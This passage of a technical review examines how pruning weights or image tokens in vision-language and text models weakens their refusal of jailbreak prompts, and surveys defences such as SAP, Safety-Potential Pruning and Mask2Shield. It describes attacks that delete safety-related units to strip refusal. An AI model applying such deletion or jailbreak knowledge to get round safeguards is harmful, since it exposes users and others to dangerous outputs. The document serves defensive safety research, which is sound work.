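| HiPrune | 59.8% | 63.3 | 2.79 |
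| PruMerge | 61.9% | 61.1 | 2.51 |
| TRIM | 62.3% | 63.8 | 2.31 |
| SparseVLM | 62.7% | 61.8 | 2.64 |
| FitPrune | 63.1% | 64.3 | 2.21 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2% | 64.3 | 2.74 |

All six methods for selecting which image tokens to prune lowered safety by 6 to 9 points. Removing the same number of tokens at random did not lower it, so the loss must depend on which tokens are removed, not how many. Utility fell by no more than 3.4 points, and it hardly changed with FitPrune and FasterVLM.

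HSR can't repair this loss, because every weight survived and there is none to restore.

### How losing the background could make an image more harmful

Wang and colleagues argue that the selection methods keep the main objects in an image and discard the background. In a jailbreak, the harmful content is usually in the main objects. Because attention weights sum to one, the attention that had gone to the background moves to the remaining tokens, including the harmful ones.

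They express this as a ratio. Each token has an attention score, and the exponential of that score determines its share of attention. Let $S$ be the sum of these exponentials over the harmful visual tokens and $N$ the sum over the harmless ones. The harmful tokens' share of the attention to the image is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Suppose $S$ is 4 and $N$ is 6, with 300 background tokens contributing 0.02 each, so the harmful share is 0.4. If pruning removes 250 of the background tokens, $N$ falls to 1 and the harmful share rises to 0.8, although the harmful tokens are unchanged. If pruning instead removes half of each kind, $S$ is 2, $N$ is 3 and the share is still 0.4.

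The ratio overstates the effect because it leaves out attention to the user's text. If the text tokens add 10 to the denominator, removing the background raises the harmful share only from 0.20 to 0.27. Randomly removing half the visual tokens instead lowers it from 0.20 to 0.13, because all the text remains. This fits the results for heavier random pruning on MM-SafetyBench, where the ASR stayed within about a point of the original 59.4% until 70% of the tokens were gone, then fell to 52.2% at 90% and 34.9% at 99%. But a model that receives only 1% of an image may also be unable to tell what the harmful request is.

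To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues changed the attention directly in a model pruned with TRIM. They divided the attention scores of the image tokens by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax, which spreads attention more evenly when $\tau$ is above 1. They measured the spread by its entropy, where $\alpha_i$ is the share of image attention that token $i$ receives:

$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

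Using natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.39 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 30 tokens, and 2.31 to attention spread evenly over about 10. As Wang and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and the ASR on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%. The set of tokens stayed the same, so concentrated attention seems to make the model less safe.

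However, accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of science questions with images, varied between 60% and 69% during this experiment. The model normally scores 69% after TRIM, so spreading the attention must have lowered its score by up to nine points at some settings. Some of the drop in ASR could come from this damage to the model.

Entropy also explains little about the differences between the six selection methods. FasterVLM has the highest ASR but the second-highest entropy. On MM-SafetyBench, HiPrune has an ASR of 69.4% at an entropy of 2.79, while TRIM has an ASR of only 58% when a higher temperature brings its entropy to about the same level. ASR probably depends more on which tokens receive the attention than on how concentrated the attention is.

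In a further experiment, removing the foreground lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 50.0%, which supports the idea that the harm is mostly in the foreground. Removing the background raised the ASR to 65.87%, with a ScienceQA score of 69.46. Both numbers are identical to those for TRIM, so this is probably the same result listed again and not independent evidence.

Wang and colleagues also cite two models that compress the whole image into a few learned tokens instead of discarding some of the image tokens. LLaVA-Mini, which uses a single visual token, had an average ASR of 32.0%, and LLaVA-MQT had 46.8%, both lower than unpruned LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more balanced attention. But LLaVA-Mini and LLaVA-MQT were trained separately, so the lower ASR could come from the training rather than the compression. A fair comparison would train the same model on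 the same data with and without compression.

### Shifting attention away from harmful tokens

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), works while the model is running and requires no training. It first looks for harmful tokens among those that pruning kept, using this score for each token $v$:

$$\text{score}(v) = \bar{a}(v)\left(1-\cos(v, v_{\text{safe}})\right)$$

Here $\bar{a}(v)$ is the average attention from the user's text to the token, and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the model's internal representation of an instruction to answer safely. A token scores highly if it gets a lot of attention and its representation differs from $v_{\text{safe}}$. SAP selects the ten highest-scoring tokens.

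It then replaces the least important 10% of the kept tokens with randomly chosen discarded ones, so the number of kept tokens stays the same. Finally, it moves 60% of the attention on the ten selected tokens to the restored tokens in equal shares. If the ten tokens had 0.50 of the attention, they would keep 0.20 and the restored tokens would gain 0.30 in total.

| Pruning method | ASR without SAP | ASR with SAP | Utility without SAP | Utility with SAP |
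|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| HiPrune | 59.8% | 48.6% | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| PruMerge | 61.9% | 44.8% | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2% | 47.6% | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1% | 48.6% | 64.3 | 62.9 |

SAP lowered the attack success rate by 11 to 17 points with little change in utility. Latency was 94 milliseconds for the unpruned model, 56 with TRIM, and 57 with TRIM and SAP, so SAP kept nearly all of the speed gain. But close to half of the attacks still succeeded. Also, none of the utility tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

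With SAP, the pruned models were safer than the unpruned one, whose ASR was 54.0%. By Li and colleagues' measure, the ratio of safety realignment would be between 146% and 217%. SAP therefore does more than repair pruning damage. It is probably a general defence against harmful images, and the same shift of attention might also make the unpruned model safer.

The change in attention accounts for most of the safety gain, while the restored tokens seem mainly to protect utility. With TRIM, restoring tokens without shifting attention lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. Shifting attention without restoring tokens lowered it to 53.6%, but also lowered MMBench accuracy from 66.9% to 63.2%. With both steps, the ASR was 52.8% and MMBench accuracy was 67.3%.

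The paper's claim that SAP reduces ASR by up to 62% comes from a different version of SAP, which also shifts attention within the user's text. With FasterVLM, this version lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, a fall of 62 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report no utility scores for it. A model that attends less to parts of an instruction might also follow harmless instructions less well.

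When Wang and colleagues calculated the attention shift from the average of all heads, the ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 67.3%, slightly worse than with no remedy. Calculating it separately for each head lowered the ASR to 52.8%. Heads evidently differ in which harmful tokens they attend to, so it might be enough to shift attention only in the heads that HSR ranks highest by Ships score, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

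### Conflicting results on newer models

The loss of safety in LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to other LVLMs. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, tested LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES, which combines harmful text with harmful pictures. They used GPT-5 mini to judge the responses and gave a separate score to irrelevant answers from models that had misunderstood the request, so these did not count as refusals. The judge agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 responses. The table shows the average rate of genuine refusal:

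| Compression method | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 40.0% |
| FastV | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| PDrop | 23.6% | 39.1% |
| Average pooling | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| VTW | 21.9% | 32.0% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 32.8% | 50.1% |

Three of the four existing methods left Qwen2.5-VL's average almost unchanged, but the averages hide large shifts on individual benchmarks. With FastV, genuine refusals fell from 20.3% to 3.5% on FigStep but rose from 60.8% to 72.6% on HADES.

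Gu and colleagues designed their own method to improve safety, which removes the visual tokens that the later part of the user's text attends to least, on the theory that these tokens are poorly aligned with language and interfere with the model's refusals. Removing the tokens that received the most attention made the model less safe, and removing tokens at random gave results in between.

This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that text-guided methods such as SparseVLM, which also keep the tokens most relevant to the text, made LLaVA-1.5 less safe. The difference could come from the models or from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues counted unsafe answers and Gu and colleagues counted refusals. Discarding visual tokens in the middle of the language model also has a different effect from discarding them at the start, because by then the text positions have absorbed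 much of the information from the image.

Gu and colleagues chose the layer and the share of tokens separately for each benchmark, using 30% of its prompts, and tested on the rest. They also tried using layer 14 for all benchmarks, this time identifying refusals by stock phrases. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate still rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on FigStep, but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench. Their method also lowered the model's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 861 to 753 out of 1,000.

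A safety prompt had a much larger effect than the choice of tokens. AdaShield, a defence that adds such a prompt, raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on FigStep from 19.0% to 72.0% without token pruning, and to 93.8% when combined with Gu and colleagues' method. The model's score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, fell by about 2% with AdaShield alone and 4% with the combination.

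## Protecting refusal before or during pruning

HSR starts with a model that has already lost some of its safety. Developers who haven't pruned yet can instead take refusal into account when choosing which weights to delete, protect certain parts of the model whenever a prompt looks harmful, or train the model beforehand so that refusal depends on more of the network. The simplest option is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the calibration set.

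### Refusals in the calibration set

If the calibration set contains both harmless examples and refusals, the squared input norms in the Wanda score add up:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\sqrt{\lVert X_j^{\text{harmless}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert X_j^{\text{refusal}}\rVert_2^2}$$

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.4 had an input with a norm of 0.2 on harmless data and 5 on harmful prompts. Its score on harmless data alone was 0.08, so Wanda deleted it. With both kinds of data, its score is 0.4 × √(0.04 + 25), or about 2.0. Adding harmful prompts would raise other weights' scores too, but a weight whose input is unusually strong during refusals moves up the ranking.

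This adds no computation when the model runs and leaves the sparsity unchanged. It also avoids two problems with restoring weights afterwards. A 2:4 pattern stays intact, because the pruning method chooses within the pattern from the start, and SparseGPT's adjustments to the surviving weights take harmful prompts into account. However, every extra weight kept for refusal replaces one that was more useful for ordinary tasks.

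Chhabra and Khalili's results on two text-only models are encouraging. Calibrating Wanda on refusals avoided about three quarters of the rise in attack success rate (ASR) under their suffix attack. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* found a large loss of refusals despite including safety data in its calibration set, but it removed whole layers, so the calibration data could influence far fewer pruning choices.

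Li and colleagues could have run this test on LVLMs, since HSR already uses refusals from VLGuard to score weights. They pruned with only harmless examples, so it is unclear how much HSR would add if the pruning method used the same refusals.

### Keeping the weights that respond to a safety prompt

Li, Wang and Duan propose Safety-Potential Pruning, which identifies weights whose inputs become stronger when the model receives a safety prompt. The calibration set has 128 images of alcohol, blood, cigarettes, guns, insulting gestures and knives, each with a request to describe the scene. The model processes each example with and without the safety prompt, which instructs it to answer sensitive content only with an apology. Qwen2-VL-7B answered nearly every such request without the prompt but refused about 60% with it.

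For input $j$ of a weight matrix, let $A_j^{S}$ be its activations with the safety prompt and $A_j^{NS}$ its activations without it. The method calculates how much the squared norm grows and uses the result to score each weight:

$$S_j = \lVert A_j^{S}\rVert_2^2 - \lVert A_j^{NS}\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{Score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\sqrt{\max(S_j, 0)}$$

Safety-Potential Pruning then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. Suppose two weights are both 0.4. The first has an input norm of 5 with or without the safety prompt, while the second has an input norm that grows from 0.2 to 1 when the prompt is added. Without the prompt, Wanda would score them 2.0 and 0.08, so it would delete the second before the first. Safety-Potential Pruning scores them 0 and 0.39, which reverses the order.

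The score does not account for ordinary tasks, so it is surprising that the pruned models still work. Part of the reason may be that the method deletes many of the same weights whatever the prompt. When Li, Wang and Duan replaced the safety prompt with "You are a helpful assistant", the two sets of deleted weights had a Jaccard index of roughly 0.5 to 0.75, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves of a matrix.

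The table gives the average defence rate, in percent, on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailbreakV-28K. The pruned models also received the safety prompt during the test:

| Model | Unpruned, no prompt | Unpruned, with prompt | Pruned, 20% | Pruned, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 78.0 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 72.7 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.3 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 99.2 |
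| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.4 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 58.7 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 94.1 |

At 50% sparsity, all five pruned models had a higher defence rate than either their unpruned versions with the same prompt or the versions pruned with Wanda. The gain was tiny for Qwen2-VL-2B, and SparseGPT did better on that model. For every model, adding the safety prompt raised the defence rate more than the pruning did. For LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, the prompt added 13.6 points and the pruning added 5.5.

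That model was almost equally safe at 20% and 50% sparsity, but its accuracy on TextVQA fell from 64.5% to 57.5%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.4%. Li, Wang and Duan describe both models' accuracy at 50% sparsity as comparable to Wanda's.

The best evidence that the method does more than damage the model comes from LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral at 20% sparsity. Calibrating with the safety prompt gave a defence rate of 99.0% on FigStep, compared with 75.6% for the general prompt, with nearly identical TextVQA scores. At 50% sparsity, the general prompt gave the higher defence rate on FigStep (100% compared with 89.2%), but the TextVQA score was 10 points lower. For Qwen2-VL-7B at 20% sparsity, the choice of calibration prompt changed the defence rates by less than two points.

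Results also depend on the wording of the safety prompt. Li, Wang and Duan compared four prompts on Qwen2-VL-7B. After pruning, the most effective prompt listed forbidden content in detail and explicitly told the model to refuse. A general reminder to be responsible and a prompt that asked the model to explain each refusal were less effective. The best prompt for the unpruned model was not necessarily the best after pruning.

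The method may mostly strengthen refusals that a model already tends to give. In tests on text-only models at 50% sparsity, it raised Llama-2-7B-chat's defence rate from 69.6% to 91.6% without a safety prompt at run time. Vicuna-7B, which had resisted few of the same jailbreaks, improved only from 5.4% to 6.3%. With the safety prompt, Vicuna-7B's defence rate fell from 13.0% to 8.2%.

Li, Wang and Duan did not measure how often the pruned models refuse harmless requests. This is a serious gap because they prompt the model not to describe alcohol or weapons, which appear in many innocent pictures. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* tested a different safety prompt on unpruned LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral and found that the prompt raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 17.0% to 66.3%.

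### Deleting weights that support harmful answers

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* also proposes a pruning method, which deletes weights that are more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. The researchers first collect responses from the model they want to prune, use Llama Guard 4 to label them safe or unsafe, and select 32 varied examples of each. They then calculate a Wanda score for every weight on each set, counting only the response, and divide one by the other:

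$$I_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}^{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{ij}^{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the scores use Wanda's norm for each input, the size of the weight almost cancels out of the ratio. Suppose an input has a norm of 3 on unsafe answers and 1 on safe ones. A weight of 0.4 on that input scores 1.2 and 0.4, while a weight of 0.04 scores 0.12 and 0.04, so both have a ratio of about 3. The method therefore tends to delete large and small weights on the same inputs together.

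The researchers normalize the ratios within each matrix and find the matrix whose top 10% of weights have the highest total. They delete those weights, recalculate the scores and repeat until they have removed at least 3% of the model's weights. A slower version, called beam search, explores several sequences of deletions and is meant to keep those that make unsafe answers less likely while preserving safe ones. The paper's formula would favour the opposite, probably because of a sign error.

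The researchers applied beam search to LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They measured unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench, and another model rated the quality of its ordinary answers about images from 1 to 10:

| Defence | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 17.0% | 7.88 |
| Pruning with beam search | 1.96% | 26.3% | 6.45 |
| Safety prompt | 2.49% | 66.3% | 6.36 |
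| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 7.06 |

Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the internal representations that lead to harmful answers. Pruning gave nearly the same safety as the prompt and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. The general performance rating fell by 1.4 points out of 10, so the paper's description of this loss as negligible is hard to accept. The harmless requests were text-only, so the test doesn't show how the model treats harmless images.

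The effect on harmless requests varied among text-only models. Mistral-7B gave fewer unsafe answers (1.17%, down from 22.8%) but refused 46.0% of the harmless requests, up from 22.7%. A version of Llama 3 refused fewer harmless requests after pruning, 24.3% compared with 43.0%.

Pruning Mistral-7B took under 8 minutes with the fastest version and 41 minutes with beam search, and both needed 18 gigabytes of graphics memory. The pruned model runs at its usual speed, but removing 3% of the weights saves almost nothing, so a developer who needs a smaller model still has to compress it. The method also worked on a model already quantized to 8 bits, but the researchers did not combine it with ordinary high-sparsity pruning, which might undo the gain in safety.

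It may seem odd that deleting weights can make a model refuse more. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, offer an explanation from text-only models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They score weights on harmful answers with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[W_{ij}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

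Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes this loss by about $-I_{ij}$, so a strongly negative score means the weight helps the model write the answer. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for harmless tasks. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model, greatly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks. Deleting random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have this effect.

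One reason refusals rise is that the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one. Suppose the only options are "Sure", with a score of 2, and "Sorry", with a score of 1. The model starts with "Sorry" 27% of the time. If a deletion lowers the score of "Sure" to 0.5, that share rises to 62%, even though the score of "Sorry" hasn't changed.

Orgad and colleagues also conclude that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal, because the pruned models refused more harmless questions about finance. When the researchers disabled refusal as well, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the deletion had also damaged the models' ability to write harmful answers.

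These findings make it more plausible that restoring certain weights can reduce safety, as Li and colleagues inferred from their tests of HSR. They also point to a weakness in HSR's scores, which ignore the direction of a weight's effect. The SNIP version takes the absolute value of the effect on a refusal, so a weight that makes the refusal less likely can score as highly as one that supports it. The Wanda and SparseGPT versions also ignore direction. Keeping the sign would let HSR exclude weights that seem to suppress refusal, though it would still estimate each weight's effect as if all the others stayed in place.

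### Protecting channels while the model runs

Dynamic pruning selects which parts of a model to skip for each batch of prompts. One such method, Probe Pruning, sends a small part of the input through a few layers, uses the resulting activations to estimate which channels matter, and skips the others. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds protection for refusal to this method in a version called Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP).

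The developer first records how active each channel is on harmful and harmless prompts. AAPP converts these records into two distributions, $q^{\text{harm}}$ and $q^{\text{safe}}$, whose values each add up to one, and does the same for the current input, $p$. It then measures how far the input is from each:

$$KL_{\text{harm}} = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c^{\text{harm}}}, \qquad KL_{\text{safe}} = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c^{\text{safe}}}$$

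If the input is closer to the harmful record, a gate protects the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels and AAPP has to skip 300. It normally keeps the 700 with the highest scores. When the gate opens, AAPP reserves 300 of the 700 places for the channels most active on harmful prompts and fills the other 400 by score.

The rule printed in the paper opens the gate when $KL_{\text{harm}}$ exceeds $KL_{\text{safe}}$ by some margin. A larger KL divergence means a greater distance, so this rule would protect the channels when the prompt looks harmless. The rest of the paper describes the opposite, so the formula's sign is probably reversed.

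Patel and colleagues tested three models on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial text prompts, while skipping 30% of the channels in the layers they pruned. They report that Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of the prompts with AAPP, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when the skipped channels were chosen at random. AAPP's refusal rate was therefore 50% higher than Probe Pruning's in relative terms. Their text also gives a 37% improvement for the same model, and one of the two figures presumably belongs to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The improvement for Gemma-3-12B-IT was 13%.

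They also compared the pruned models' decisions with those of the unpruned models, whose accuracy they set at 100%. In the paper's table, at the same pruning ratio, Llama-2-7B-chat has an accuracy of 74.1% with AAPP and 62.4% with Probe Pruning, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 85.8% with AAPP and 82.0% with Probe Pruning. Some Llama 2 figures in the paper's text differ from the table, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but AAPP did better on both models.

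AAPP reduces computation, but the device still has to store all the weights because the next batch may need different channels. It also has to run the probe every time. If the gate makes one decision for a whole batch, a single harmful prompt among many harmless ones might not open it. AAPP would probably need new records for prompts with images, since Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA represents such prompts differently from text.

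### Spreading refusal over more of the model

Two recent methods train text-only models to keep refusing when some of their feed-forward units are missing. Both are meant to defend against people who download an open model and deliberately delete the units that refusal depends on. Neither was designed for ordinary compression, which removes weights but isn't intended to make the model less safe.

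Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, first look for units whose activity differs most between closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They silence the most important of these and fine-tune the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. As training continues, they silence more of the units until all are inactive, and then restore them all. The finished model has its original safety units as well as whatever the rest of the network has learned.

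To test the trained models, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let an attacker search them again for safety units and delete those units. They then scored the answers for harmful content on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lowered the score after the attack from 0.81 to 0.11 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.71 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning Gemma without silencing any units lowered its score only to 0.52, and silencing random units during training lowered it only to 0.50. This is good evidence that silencing the right units matters.

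None of the four trained models refused more than 4% of harmless XSTest prompts, although the training data included other XSTest prompts. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by up to 3.2 points. The method uses 2,000 training examples and has to keep a second, frozen copy of the model in memory during training.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, silence the safety units only while the model is learning to refuse harmful prompts. In the same training step, the complete model answers a harmless prompt and learns to match the answer of a frozen copy of the original. The total loss combines the two:

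$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{masked}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}^{\text{unmasked}}$$

The silenced units can't contribute to lowering the first term, so the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. The second term discourages the model from refusing everything. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave no harmful answers after an attack, but 73 of its 100 answers to ordinary mathematics problems contained refusal phrases. With both terms, it gave 2 harmful answers to 313 harmful prompts, and none of its mathematics answers contained refusal phrases.

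After an attack, the ten models tested gave 80 to 279 harmful answers out of 313 without Mask2Shield and 1 to 44 with it. Most training runs took less than an hour on one GPU. The effect on ordinary ability varied, and Gemma-7B's accuracy on math problems fell from 33.2% to 26.5%.

Whether this kind of training would help after ordinary pruning depends on how pruning causes the safety loss. If pruning deletes a few specialised weights, other parts of the model could take over. If it causes small errors throughout the network, those other parts would be damaged too, and training would help mainly if it made "Sorry" more likely relative to "Sure", so that the errors were less likely to reverse their order.

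A control experiment in *Mask2Shield* comes closest to testing ordinary compression. Ying, Xu and colleagues randomly deleted up to 10% of the feed-forward units from a trained Llama-3.2-1B, which then gave no more than 2 harmful answers to the 313 prompts. They did not repeat this on the untrained model, which gave only 2 harmful answers before any deletion, so the result doesn't show that training helped. A better test would prune both versions with Wanda at 50% sparsity. The training could also use the weights that Wanda would delete, instead of a set of safety units.

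### Comparisons with HSR

None of these methods' main experiments includes HSR. Li, Wang and Duan cite it but compare their method only with ordinary pruning, and the experiments on AAPP, Addition by Subtraction and Mask2Shield use only text prompts. The closest thing to a comparison is LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, on which researchers have tested HSR and two of the alternatives:

| | HSR after Wanda | Safety-Potential Pruning | *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* |
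|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 50% | 50% | About 3% |
| Safety prompt during the test | No | Yes | No |
| Test prompts | SafeBench, Ch3Ef | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
| ASR of the unpruned model | 14.69% | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| ASR after the method | 14.57% | 16.5% | 1.96% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not measured | Not measured | 26.3%, up from 17.0% |

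The methods can't be ranked by ASR because the prompts, judges and sparsity levels differ. HSR brought the model back to its original ASR. The other two methods lowered ASR below the original level, but one relied on a safety prompt and the other removed very few weights.

A fair comparison would prune three copies of one LVLM, removing half of the language-model weights from each. The first copy would use Wanda with harmless calibration data, the second would use Wanda with refusals added to that data, and the third would use Safety-Potential Pruning. Researchers would test each copy with and without HSR, and with and without a safety prompt, on both harmful and harmless requests. The most useful result for developers would be how much HSR improves the second copy. If it adds little, they could get the same benefit by changing the calibration data instead of repairing the model after pruning.
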